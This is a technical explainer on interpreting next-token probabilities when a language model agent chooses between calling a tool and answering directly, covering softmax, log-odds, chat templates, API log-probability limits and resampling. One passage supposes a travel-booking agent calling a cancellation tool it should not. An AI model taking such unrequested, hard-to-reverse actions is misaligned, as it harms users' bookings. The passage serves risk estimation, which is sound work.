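# Reading next-token probabilities when a language model agent chooses between a tool call and an answer

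## How the choice between a tool call and an answer becomes a probability

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token. A language model agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for example by searching the web, querying a database or sending an email. At each step, the agent either requests one of these actions (a tool call) or replies to the user in text (a direct answer). Because the model generates one token at a time, a single token often determines which of the two it produces, and the model assigns that token a probability before any tool runs.

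The probability is often very close to 1. Take an agent with one tool, web_search, and a user who asks in what year humans first landed on the Moon. The answer, 1969, will not change, and nearly any current model can give it without looking it up. Suppose the model nonetheless gives a probability of 0.998 to starting a search (a figure invented for illustration). The model may have compared searching with answering and found searching clearly better, but we can't tell from the number alone, because of how the probability is computed.

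### One turn of an agent

The model's input starts with the prompt scaffold, the fixed part of an agent's prompt, which contains role instructions, descriptions of the tools, and a template for formatting a call. The user's request, such as a dozen-word question about the Moon, comes after it and may be a tiny share of the whole. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses customer-service conversations in which the model had 16 to 43 tools available and 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of input.

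Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a documentation page for its widely used Transformers library, describes a complete turn in which a model uses a tool. The developer writes a function that returns the temperature at a location. The library puts the function's name, its arguments and their types, and its written description into the prompt, but leaves out the code inside the function. When a user asks for the temperature in Paris, the model outputs a short block of text containing the function's name, the location "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius", then stops. "A model cannot actually call the tool itself," Hugging Face writes, so the developer's program has to read the block, run the function and add the result, 22, to the conversation. The model then runs again on the updated conversation and outputs a sentence that gives the temperature.

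A tool call is only text until a parser reads the block. The parser is an ordinary program that looks for fixed patterns in the output and turns the matching text into a function name and a set of arguments. The agent acts on the world only through this step.

For the Moon question, the model may call web_search with a query about the first Moon landing, in which case the program runs the search and the model answers on its second run. Or the model may answer immediately, beginning with "Humans first landed". The decision point is the position in the output where the model either starts a tool call or starts something else. The call token is the token that opens a tool call, and it differs between models. The call probability is the probability of the call token at the decision point, given everything before it. A "direct answer" is any reply in ordinary text without a tool call, including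 a question to the user.

### From scores to probabilities

A token is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. Special markers, such as the one that opens a tool call, can also be tokens.

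For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Suppose the model in the Moon example had only three: the call token, "Humans" (as in "Humans first landed on the Moon in 1969") and "The" (as in "The first landing was in 1969"). With invented logits of 8.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the sum of the exponentials is 2,987.09, and the calculation comes out like this:

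| Token | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call token | 8.0 | 2,980.96 | 0.9979 | −0.002 |
| "Humans" | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.0015 | −6.50 |
| "The" | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.0006 | −7.50 |

The call probability is 0.998, rounded to three places. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So we can't tell from the probability alone whether the call token's logit was high or the other two were low.

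The last column holds the natural logarithm of the probability. Software usually reports this instead of the probability itself, partly because the log-probability of a whole sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied. Log-probabilities also show differences that disappear when percentages are rounded. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked example for developers, has a model sort news headlines into categories and prints the two most probable tokens for each headline. The second most probable token has a log-probability of −18.75 for a headline about a smartphone and −16.0 for one about a mayor. Both print as 0.0%, although the mayor headline's token is about 16 times as probable.

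Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has the same share. For the three tokens in the table, entropy is about 0.016, against a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. Nearly nine tenths of that 0.016 comes from the two improbable tokens. Entropy doesn't show which option is more probable. A model that gave 0.9979 to "Humans" and 0.0015 to the call token would have the same entropy but behave in the opposite way.

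The agent must still select a token from the probability distribution before it can act. The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Under greedy decoding, the agent makes a call every time, whether the call probability is 0.998 or 0.51. Under sampling, an agent with a call probability of 0.998 would begin with ordinary text about twice in 1,000 runs, and somebody who repeated the Moon question 1,000 times would have roughly an 86% chance of seeing this at least once.

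Before sampling a token, the software divides every logit by a temperature τ and then applies softmax. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". The most likely word, "all", has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, which rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at τ = 10, close to an even split. In the Moon example, a temperature of 2 would lower the call probability from 0.998 to 0.941, while a temperature of 0.5 would leave all other tokens with a combined probability of less than 3 in a million. Because the same logits give different probabilities at different temperatures, 0.998 is ambiguous unless the temperature is known. From here on, call probabilities refer to τ = 1.

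### Training, written reasoning and the model's interior

Any preference for tool calls comes from the logits, not the softmax formula, and training shapes the logits. A model first learns to predict ordinary web text, and developers then train it further on the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example conversations with suitable responses and adjust the model to make each token of those responses more probable. If an example shows a search after a factual question, the call token is the correct next token, regardless of why someone included the search. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, a set of lecture slides from Boston University, describe this as learning from experience, whereas fine-tuning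 copies data. The scoring procedure matters a great deal, because if it checks only whether the final answer was right, a needless search that ends in "1969" scores as high as answering straight away. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also grades the decision. It distinguishes four actions (answering, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, and admitting that the request has no answer) and pairs each decision point with a reference action, so a call counts as a failure wherever the reference is one of the other three.

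Many current models write out their reasoning, also known as chain of thought, before they act. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* reproduces a sample output from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for a question about the weather in San Francisco. The reasoning restates the request, raises the question of the user's location, settles on San Francisco, and ends with the sentence "We will call function get_current_weather" before the call begins. The call probability is conditional on all the text before the decision point, including that announcement, so a value near 1 there is unsurprising and shows only that the model follows its own last sentence. The more interesting choice, if there was one, lies earlier in the reasoning. An experiment is needed to tell whether the reasoning produced the choice or only justified one that was already made.

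Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look inside it. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this list into logits. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of these numbers to a threshold, to predict a property such as whether a tool call will follow. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present in a form that is easy to read off, although the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream partway through the computation and checking whether the output changes for the same prompt. Gong and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb,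 such as "write" (which led to a call) and "discuss" (which led to text). They averaged the difference in the model's activations across the pairs to get a vector. When they added this vector at one layer, the model began its response to every held-out "discuss"-type request with a call. When they subtracted it, the model began its response to every "write"-type request with text.

### Deliberation and learned rules

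People usually want to know whether the 0.998 came from deliberation or a learned rule. Deliberation here means that intermediate steps weigh reasons for and against the action, and the choice depends on those steps. In the Moon example, one step would have to represent that the date is fixed and already known, another that a search might supply a source to cite, and the outcome would have to change if one of those considerations changed. A learned rule is a direct mapping, acquired in training, from features of the prompt to an action, such as "If the request is a factual question and the prompt lists a search tool, call the tool." A model that follows this rule searches for the date of the Moon landing just as it searches for this morning's exchange rate, whether or not it already knows the answer.

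One definition is strict and the other is loose, and they overlap because a learned rule can agree with good reasons. The rule "Search when the question is about something recent" gives the right action most of the time, because a model lacks facts that postdate its training. Similarly, an experienced driver checks the mirror before changing lanes without reconsidering each time whether to do so. Calling something a learned rule therefore doesn't mean it is a mistake. The concern is with cases where the rule leads to an action that the reasons don't support, and the Moon question was chosen as one of these cases.

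A model can also go through intermediate steps without writing any reasoning, because a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token's distribution, can compute several things in sequence. Gong and colleagues switched off written reasoning in Qwen3-8B and copied activations from one prompt of a pair into the other, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the copy affected the outcome when made at the verb. In later layers, it did so at the last position of the prompt, which predicts the first output token, so information had moved between these positions before the model produced any output. Most of the difference between the two requests built up across layers 20 to 23, and the layers after that turned it into a call token or ordinary text.

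It is harder to tell whether any of this counts as deliberation. The team labelled one group of internal features as signalling that a tool is unnecessary, and these were more active on the "discuss" requests, which seems like a reason against calling. But each pair of prompts differed in a single verb, and a rule based on verbs would probably produce much the same activity. Several steps in one pass are compatible with weighing reasons but don't establish it.

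The probability does not measure how much computation went into the choice. In a transformer, the network design behind most current models, each token passes through a column of layers, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it. In the standard version, the column has the same height for every token, though adaptive designs let some tokens leave early. A call token with a probability of 0.998 therefore goes through as many layers as one at 0.51, or as a comma. A longer prompt increases the computation in each pass because there is more text to take into account, but that increase depends on the prompt's length rather than the question's difficulty. A standard model can spend more computation on a difficult choice only by writing more tokens first, since each one requires another pass through all the layers.

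## Recording the full distribution at the decision point

The probability of a tool call applies to one position in one exact prompt. To record it, a developer renders the prompt as the model will receive it, finds the first token position where a call and an answer differ, and reads the log-probabilities there. The developer then groups the tokens into events, such as "call" and "answer", and samples the same prompt many times to check that the frequency of each event matches its probability. A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a plausible number such as 0.998.

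### Rendering the prompt

Agent software keeps a conversation as a list of messages, but the model's input is a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, converts the list into that sequence. It inserts the tool descriptions, marks where each turn begins and ends, and can add the opening of the assistant's turn. Without that opening, the most probable next token may be the marker that starts a new turn, leaving the call token with almost no probability whatever the user asked. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* includes code that renders a Qwen3 prompt with the opening in place and written reasoning switched off.

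In a conversation with several steps, the template also determines which earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it if the model's last message was a tool call. So if the Moon agent has searched once and is choosing between searching again and answering, its prompt should contain the reasoning that led to the first search. Anyone who leaves that reasoning out records a probability for a prompt the agent never receives. The system message for gpt-oss also contains the current date and a reasoning level, so the same question produces different prompts on different days.

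The list of token IDs given to the model is the safest thing to save, because text that looks identical on screen can split into different tokens.

### Where calling and answering part

The decision point is easy to find when Qwen3 runs without written reasoning. Qwen's *Key Concepts* documentation page describes a format that places each tool call between an opening and a closing marker. The opening marker is the call token, so the model's first output token is either the call token or the start of ordinary text. Gong and colleagues measured the call probability at this position. On 200 held-out coding tasks, it averaged 0.8486 for neutrally worded requests and 0.0038 for requests to discuss or explore the code.

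A model may also write text, such as "Let me look that up", before it opens a call. According to Qwen, a message with tool calls may have other content as well. A reading at the first token, "Let", would count this turn as a direct answer. The call probability therefore differs from the event probability, which is the probability that the model calls a tool at any point in its turn.

The gpt-oss models have no single token that opens a call. They begin each message with a header, and OpenAI's guide to this format, called harmony, lists three channels that the header can name: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most function calls, and "final" for text meant for the user. The first output token is a channel marker whatever comes next, so a probability near 1 at that position is uninformative. After the reasoning, the model starts a new header. A direct answer follows if this header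 names the final channel, and a call usually follows if it names the commentary channel. However, the model also uses the commentary channel for preambles, which tell the user what it is about to do. The reliable sign of a call is the recipient, the name of the function that the message goes to, which may come before or after the channel name. Calls to the built-in browser tool normally go through the analysis channel. A developer can add up the probabilities of all these paths to a call, or wait until the message ends, when the model produces one stop token for a call and a different one for a finished answer.

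When written reasoning is switched on, the decision point comes after the reasoning. Qwen3 puts its reasoning in a block with its own opening and closing tokens, and chooses between a call and text after the block closes. *System1-Arena* (2026), which compares models on multiple-choice decisions, likewise reads the probabilities of gpt-oss's answer labels after the model's reasoning message. Each reading depends on the particular reasoning sampled before it. Suppose that 70 of 100 reasoning samples for the Moon question end with a plan to search and give a call probability of 0.999, while the other 30 end with "I know this" and give 0.001 (invented figures). Every reading is close to 0 or 1, but the event probability, which is the average over the samples, is about 0.70. A developer who ran the prompt once would probably see 0.999 and might conclude that the model always searches. Some experiments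 instead force a call before any reasoning, so they measure something other than this event probability.

Some agents don't use the model's native format. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested some models with a prompt that asks for a JSON object, a standard text format for structured data, in which the first field, "needs_tool", is true or false. The decision point for those models is the token after that field name. The last field asks why a tool is or isn't necessary, so if the model keeps to that order, it writes its reason after it has chosen true or false.

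### Reading the log-probabilities

Anyone with a model's weights can read the whole distribution. One forward pass over the rendered prompt gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary (151,646 tokens for Qwen, according to its documentation). *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers from logits like these with a softmax over the full vocabulary, without a temperature or discarding unlikely tokens. It first subtracts the largest logit from all of them so that the exponentials don't become too large to store. This doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

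Saving only the call token's logit isn't enough, because the model's choice also depends on how other tokens score. Gong and colleagues found a mean call logit of 32.28 on held-out prompts where Qwen3-8B began with a call. On the matched prompts where it began with text, the mean was still 25.11, but some other token scored higher.

Most developers run open models through a serving engine, a program that handles many requests at once and returns parsed results. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, a page for users of its Dynamo serving software, recommends requesting log-probabilities whenever a call looks wrong. The normal response to a question about New York's weather contains the parsed function name and arguments, but not the marker that opened the call. With log-probabilities on, the response also includes the raw tokens in order, starting with that marker. For models with several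 channels, such as gpt-oss, Dynamo returns only the tokens of the assistant's visible content, not its reasoning.

An engine can calculate the reported values before or after it applies temperature and masks (rules that forbid certain tokens). The results can differ a great deal, and testing the engine is more reliable than assuming. In the three-token version of the Moon example, the call token's log-probability is −0.002 at temperature 1 and −0.060 at temperature 2. If a developer sends the same request at both temperatures and the reported value stays at −0.002, the engine calculates the values before it applies temperature. Comparing the values with and without a forced tool call similarly shows whether the engine calculates them before or after it applies the mask.

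### What commercial interfaces return

With a commercial model, developers get only the data the provider chooses to send. OpenAI's reference for its Responses interface offers log-probabilities "with assistant messages", meaning the text of a reply, which seems to exclude tool calls. In November 2025, the developer s-akhtar-baig (2025) tabulated OpenAI's behaviour in a GitHub pull request and found no log-probabilities when a request used ordinary functions or built-in tools, but did find them with tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. When a request combined a web search with an MCP call, log-probabilities came back only if the search came first.

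Reasoning models are even more restricted. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one of them did get some from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log-probabilities from these models with reasoning effort set to "none", but got an empty list whenever the request also enforced a JSON format. If newer models also require "none", GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't return log-probabilities at all, because OpenAI's *model guidance* lists both as not supporting that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it. Most of this evidence comes from users, and OpenAI could change the behaviour at any time, so any study that depends on log-probabilities should start with a test request.

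A user in a third thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claims without offering proof that OpenAI's reported values leave out special tokens and disguise any sampled token from outside the top 20. If the claim is right, the call token would be among those missing.

A developer can still estimate the probability of a tool call without log-probabilities by counting calls over repeated runs. Asking the model whether it would search and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" takes less computation, but it measures how the model answers that question rather than how likely it is to search.

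### Truncated lists

Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the few most probable tokens. OpenAI's 2023 recipe allowed up to five per position, and a user in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports a working request for 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. Twenty tokens cover nearly all the probability when one token has most of it, but they can miss much of it when a direct answer could begin in dozens of ways.

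A truncated list still limits the probabilities of the tokens it leaves out. No missing token can be more probable than the least probable token on the list, and the probabilities of all the missing tokens add up to 1 minus the list's total. Suppose a list has five tokens that all open ordinary text, their probabilities add up to 0.999, and the least probable has 0.0004. The call token isn't on the list, so the call probability is at most 0.0004.

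Rescaling a truncated list of probabilities so that it adds up to 1 can reverse the conclusion, as the next example shows.

### From tokens to events

Suppose an agent gets the Moon question and the model gives the following first-token probabilities. All the figures are invented.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Call token | 0.45 |
| "Humans" | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.15 |
| "Let" | 0.10 |
| All other text openings together | 0.10 |

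Greedy decoding calls the tool every time, because 0.45 is the largest single probability. Sampling at temperature 1 from the same distribution answers directly 55% of the time, if every text opening leads to a direct answer. So how often the agent searches depends partly on a setting outside the model. The call token ranks first only because direct answers split their probability among many openings, whereas a call has only one.

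An interface that listed only the top three tokens would show probabilities of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.80. Rescaling them to sum to 1 changes the call token's probability from 0.45 to 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56, which makes a tool call wrongly appear more likely than not.

The assumption that text always leads to a direct answer also needs checking. Suppose "Let" usually begins "Let me look that up", and a call follows in 80% of those cases. The event probability is the sum over first tokens of each token's probability times the share of its continuations that contain a call:

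P(event) = Σ_i p_i q_i = 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.53

Here q_i is that share for token i, and it is zero for the other openings. The call probability remains 0.45, but the agent now calls the tool in most sampled runs. Reading the first token alone cannot reveal this, because the values of q_i depend on what the model writes next.

The call token's q can also be below 1, since a call can open correctly and then contain broken arguments. *ASA* (2026), a method for adjusting tool use without retraining, counts an output as a call if and only if the parser accepts it as valid. That definition works for measuring how often the tool will run, but anyone studying the model's preference should count broken calls too, because the model started a call in those runs.

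Grouping also means merging tokens that amount to the same choice. *System1-Arena* adds the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes". In OpenAI's 2023 headline example, the runner-up for the smartphone story prints as "Technology", the same word as the winner, and the runner-up for the mayor story is "Polit", the beginning of "Politics". For the story about a tennis champion who plays in an orchestra, though, the runner-up is a different category, with "Art" at 97.23% and "Sports" at 1.39%.

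When several tools are available, one token may not distinguish them, since names such as web_search and web_fetch can start with the same token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to predict when a model will choose the wrong tool. One is the margin between the first tokens of the two best candidates, which requires no extra computation. Another is the margin between full names, which adds up the log-probabilities of each candidate name's tokens and so requires running every name through the model. A measure based on the model's internal activations predicted errors better than the first-token margin on three of four models, but did about as well as the full-name margin on all four. The rest of the name seems to carry information that the first token lacks.

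### Checking against repeated sampling

The last step is to run the prompt many times at temperature 1, count the runs that contain a call, and compare their share with the computed event probability. For an event probability p and N runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.53, it is about 0.016 with 1,000 runs, which is easily small enough to distinguish 0.53 from 0.45. With 100 runs it is 0.05, which often isn't. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern for answers at the end of written reasoning, where the differences between independent sets of samples shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

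Sampling is a poor way to measure a probability close to 1. The chance of seeing a tool call in all 1,000 runs is about 14% if the probability of a call is 0.998 and 37% if it is 0.999, so that result does little to distinguish the two values. The log-probability distinguishes them directly. The runs are still worth doing because they test whether the recorded probability describes what the agent does. If the sampled rate differs from the recorded probability by more than the standard error allows, the likely cause is a fault in the set-up.

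Many interfaces have a setting that controls tool calls. Qwen's *function calling* guide describes the options: under "auto" the model chooses whether to call a function, under "none" it can't call any, and if the developer names a function, the model calls it every time. Sending an unrelated greeting such as "hello" is a quick way to check whether calls are forced. If the call probability stays at 1, the setting is almost certainly the cause.

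An engine can guarantee a valid format with a **grammar mask**, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. NVIDIA warns that forcing a tool call can apply such a mask. Suppose the format permits only a tool call or a JSON answer, and the JSON's opening brace has a probability of 0.01, counted in the last row of the table above. The call probability then rises from 0.45 to 0.45 / 0.46, or 0.98, and a model that was more likely to answer in text looks almost certain to search. If the engine reports probabilities from after masking, exact zeros for ordinary words reveal the mask. If it reports them from before masking, the evidence is a token with a low reported probability that appears in nearly every run.

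A wrong chat template can distort the distribution. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that prompts in the wrong format cause generation errors and, at the least, worse function calling. Tokens that make no sense at that position may receive probability. The model may also spell out the call marker in several ordinary tokens, so the call token has a low probability even though the model is starting a call. Official templates can have faults too. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community repository, offers replacements for Qwen's own templates and claims that the official one for Qwen 3.8 crashes when a developer turns reasoning off.

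A parser can miss a call that the model made. NVIDIA points out that model errors and parser errors look the same in the finished response, where the list of calls may be empty or the raw call may appear as text. In the forum thread *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent that handled a few calls correctly but, on questions that required five or more, eventually produced a raw call that the software took for the final answer. A count of parsed calls would have recorded this as a direct answer. A high call probability alongside a low rate of parsed calls points to this fault, and the raw tokens show whether it occurred. NVIDIA also lists an unfixed case of the opposite error, in which text that only quotes a call marker can cause the rest of the answer to be lost.

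**Numerical differences between runs.** Computers round the results of arithmetic, and an engine may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles a different mix of requests, so the logits can change slightly even for an identical prompt. Repeating one request ten times and noting the spread of the call token's log-probability shows how large the effect is. It matters mainly when two options are almost tied, because a tiny change can then reverse a greedy choice. A change of a few hundredths would not reverse the choice in the table above, where the call token's logit is 0.81 higher than that of "Humans", or in the original Moon example, where the gap is 6.5.

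### Decision points without a marker

An entropy profile is one way to look for a choice the model makes earlier, at an ordinary word in its written reasoning, and it takes little compute. The profile records the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position in an output. Where entropy is high, the model could easily have written something else.

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, made such profiles for agents with a search engine or a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, often above its level at the start of the task, and it rose more after search results than after Python output. They attribute the rise to outside text that differs from the model's own, and the difference between tools to search returning prose while Python mostly returns definite numbers. Their training method,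 ARPO, explores extra continuations at these points. For the Moon agent, a natural place to look for a second decision would be the step after a search, when the model either answers or searches again.

Li, Wang and colleagues later compared the average entropy of the reasoning before and after each call, and had another model grade the calls (*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, 2026). On average, entropy fell after good calls and rose after poor ones in both models they tested. They describe the fall as consistent, but entropy rose very slightly after good search calls by the Llama model. These results are compatible with ARPO's, since entropy can jump for a few dozen tokens after a result and still be lower on average over the whole passage that follows. A jump just after a result therefore isn't a sign that the call was bad.

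A more serious objection is that entropy may have little to do with decisions. In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the highest-entropy positions were spread throughout the reasoning rather than gathered around tool calls. When they generated new continuations from different positions, higher-entropy tokens didn't reliably lead to more varied outcomes, and they suggest that some peaks reflect rare words. A model may also give equal probability to "wants" and "asks" after "The user", which produces high entropy but has no effect on whether it searches.

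Their remedy is a Branching Score, which multiplies entropy by a measure of how much training has raised the probability of the text that follows. As written, the formula standardises both factors within each output, so a token below average on both also gets a positive score. Computing the score requires the model from both before and after a training update, so it is useful to people who train agents but not to someone studying a finished one.

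Resampling tests a position's influence directly and works with a single model. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated one response by greedy decoding and, at each token, considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. They then generated 30 continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers. Weighting each answer by the probability of the token that led to it gives a distribution of outcomes at every position, and a sudden change in that distribution marks a forking token. This is the event probability calculation above, repeated at each position in the response, with final answers in place of calls.

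In one example, a question depended on identifying an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara and the distribution shifted almost entirely to that wrong answer. The estimated confidence in an answer could be around 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last. Some forks occurred at tokens that looked trivial. In a problem about electricity costs, the likely answer changed depending on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or "by". A statistical test found at least one fork in 63% of the responses for a task about joining the last letters of names, but in none for a task about coin flips.

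The method uses about a million tokens per response, and 30 samples per alternative still leave a lot of noise. When Bigelow, Zur and colleagues repeated the analysis on two smaller open models with hundreds of samples, most of the jitter between neighbouring tokens disappeared and the sharp forks remained. Many small ups and downs in a low-sample profile are therefore probably noise. They also developed a smoothing method that gives 30 samples roughly the accuracy of 100, although it did slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks. Resampling at fewer positions also reduces the number of tokens needed, but it can miss the fork. With 30 samples, the error near forks more than doubled when they resampled every 16 tokens instead of every 4. These results all come from multiple-choice questions, so the same settings may not suit agents.

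For tool calls, the outcome is either a call or a direct answer, so a parser can sort the continuations without a second model. Each continuation can also stop as soon as a call opens or the answer begins, which saves compute. However, when the call token has a probability of 0.998, no alternative reaches the 5% threshold, so the procedure would follow only the call and find no fork there. If the model ever had a real chance of answering the Moon question directly, resampling would have to find it earlier in the reasoning, perhaps at the word after "I should".

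## What a near-certain probability measures and how training produces it

A call probability of 0.998 is only how often one model produces the call token immediately after one exact prefix. It isn't the chance that the search is needed or that the final answer will be right. A model could give 0.998 to a search on every prompt and be wrong to search on half of them. Only a comparison with labelled outcomes can show whether such values match the rate of good calls.

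Probabilities this high are also common at tokens that nobody would call decisions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems in writing, computed the entropy at more than a million tokens, and found it was below 0.01 at 50.64% of them. A choice between two options at 0.998 has an entropy of 0.014, so more than half of the tokens in that text were more certain than the Moon agent's search. Many of the most certain tokens were word endings, fragments of code or parts of a formula, while the least certain included "wait", "however" and "suppose". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern, with 60% of reasoning tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy. A call token, like the second half of a long word, may be near-certain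 because the training text nearly always continued that way.

### Log-odds

Probabilities near 1 are hard to compare because they have so little room left to move. Log-odds don't have this problem. The log-odds of an event with probability p are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is zero at p = 0.5 and has no upper limit. The formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)) converts back. If there are only two options, L is the difference between their logits. The table shows what happens to several call probabilities when something in the prompt lowers the log-odds by 3.

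| Call probability | Odds | Log-odds | Probability after a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.82 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.998 | 499 to 1 | 6.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 | 0.998 |

Suppose a developer adds "This is a well-known date" to the Moon question and the call probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.998. That drop of 0.0019 understates the sentence's effect, because the log-odds L fall by about 3. The same change in L would take a prompt from 0.82 to 0.18 and reverse the action under greedy decoding. This flattening of p near 0 and 1 is called saturation. The slope of p with respect to L is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.002 at 0.998, so a small change in L moves the probability about 125 times less at 0.998 than at an even split.

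Prompts should therefore be compared in log-odds to measure how strongly something influences the model, but probability is the right quantity for predicting how often the agent will answer directly. The table shows the effect of a given shift in log-odds. It doesn't predict the effect of a particular sentence, because a sentence that lowers the log-odds by 3 units on one prompt may lower them by a different amount on another.

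Rounding matters more on the log-odds scale. A printed 0.998 could be anything from 0.9975 to 0.9985, or 6.0 to 6.5 in log-odds. A printed 1.000 could be any log-odds above 7.6. Saving the unrounded log-probability avoids most of this problem. If the log-probability also prints as zero, adding up the probabilities of the other tokens gives 1 − p more accurately than subtraction does.

In a two-option choice, a temperature of τ divides the log-odds by τ, because it divides both logits by τ. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 9,801 to 1, a probability of 0.9999, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root, giving 9.95 to 1, or 0.909. The less likely option is then sampled about once in 10,000 draws at the low temperature and once in 11 at the high one. With more than two options, the rule is only approximate. For the three-token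 Moon example at a temperature of 2, it gives 0.957, but the actual value is 0.941 because the two openings of a direct answer each gain probability at the higher temperature.

### The remaining 0.2%

An agent makes many decisions, so an action that is improbable at each one can become likely overall. Suppose an agent that books travel has a tool for cancelling bookings, and at each decision it has a 0.001 probability of calling the tool when it shouldn't. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent that makes 50 decisions per task reaches 1,000 after 20 tasks. How much this small probability matters depends on the action. For the Moon agent, the improbable action is answering "1969" without a search, which harms nobody.

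Testing for rare actions takes many samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, a tester needs n runs such that (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. For p = 0.002, n is 1,497, and in general n is about 3/p. Conversely, if 100 runs contain no direct answer, the tester can rule out only rates above about 3% at the same 95% level.

Independence is a strong assumption here. An average of 0.001 may mean a small risk on every prompt, or it may mean that the agent always takes the bad action on one prompt in 1,000. If the 1,000 decisions cover each prompt once, the chance of at least one bad action is 63% in the first case and 100% in the second. Running one ordinary prompt thousands of times would never reveal the second case, so a test needs many different prompts as well as many runs.

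Decoding settings can also reduce the remaining probability to zero. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set value and discards the rest. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, following the model's official evaluation protocol. If the engine applies temperature first, any token whose probability is then above 0.8 is the only one left to draw. When there are only two options, this happens to a call whose original probability is above about 0.73. An agent at 0.75 and an agent at 0.998 would then both search every time from that prefix, although their log-odds differ by about 5.

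### Saturation from imitating examples

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next in each example. Take all the training contexts that the model can't tell apart at the decision point, and suppose the example contains a call in a fraction f of them. If the model gives the call a probability of p, its average loss is

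loss(p) = −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

The derivative is −f/p + (1 − f)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = f. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so the minimum is at p = f, and the best prediction is the frequency in the data. Ma and colleagues rely on the same property when they train a model to state its confidence, since under this kind of scoring rule the best value to state is the true rate of success.

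So a call probability of 0.998 may mean that 998 of every 1,000 similar training examples contained a search. The formula doesn't include the reason for those searches, and a developer may have included them only to demonstrate the search tool. The probability also depends on which contexts the model treats as similar. If it groups the Moon question with questions about current prices, the searches in the price examples raise the call probability for the Moon question too.

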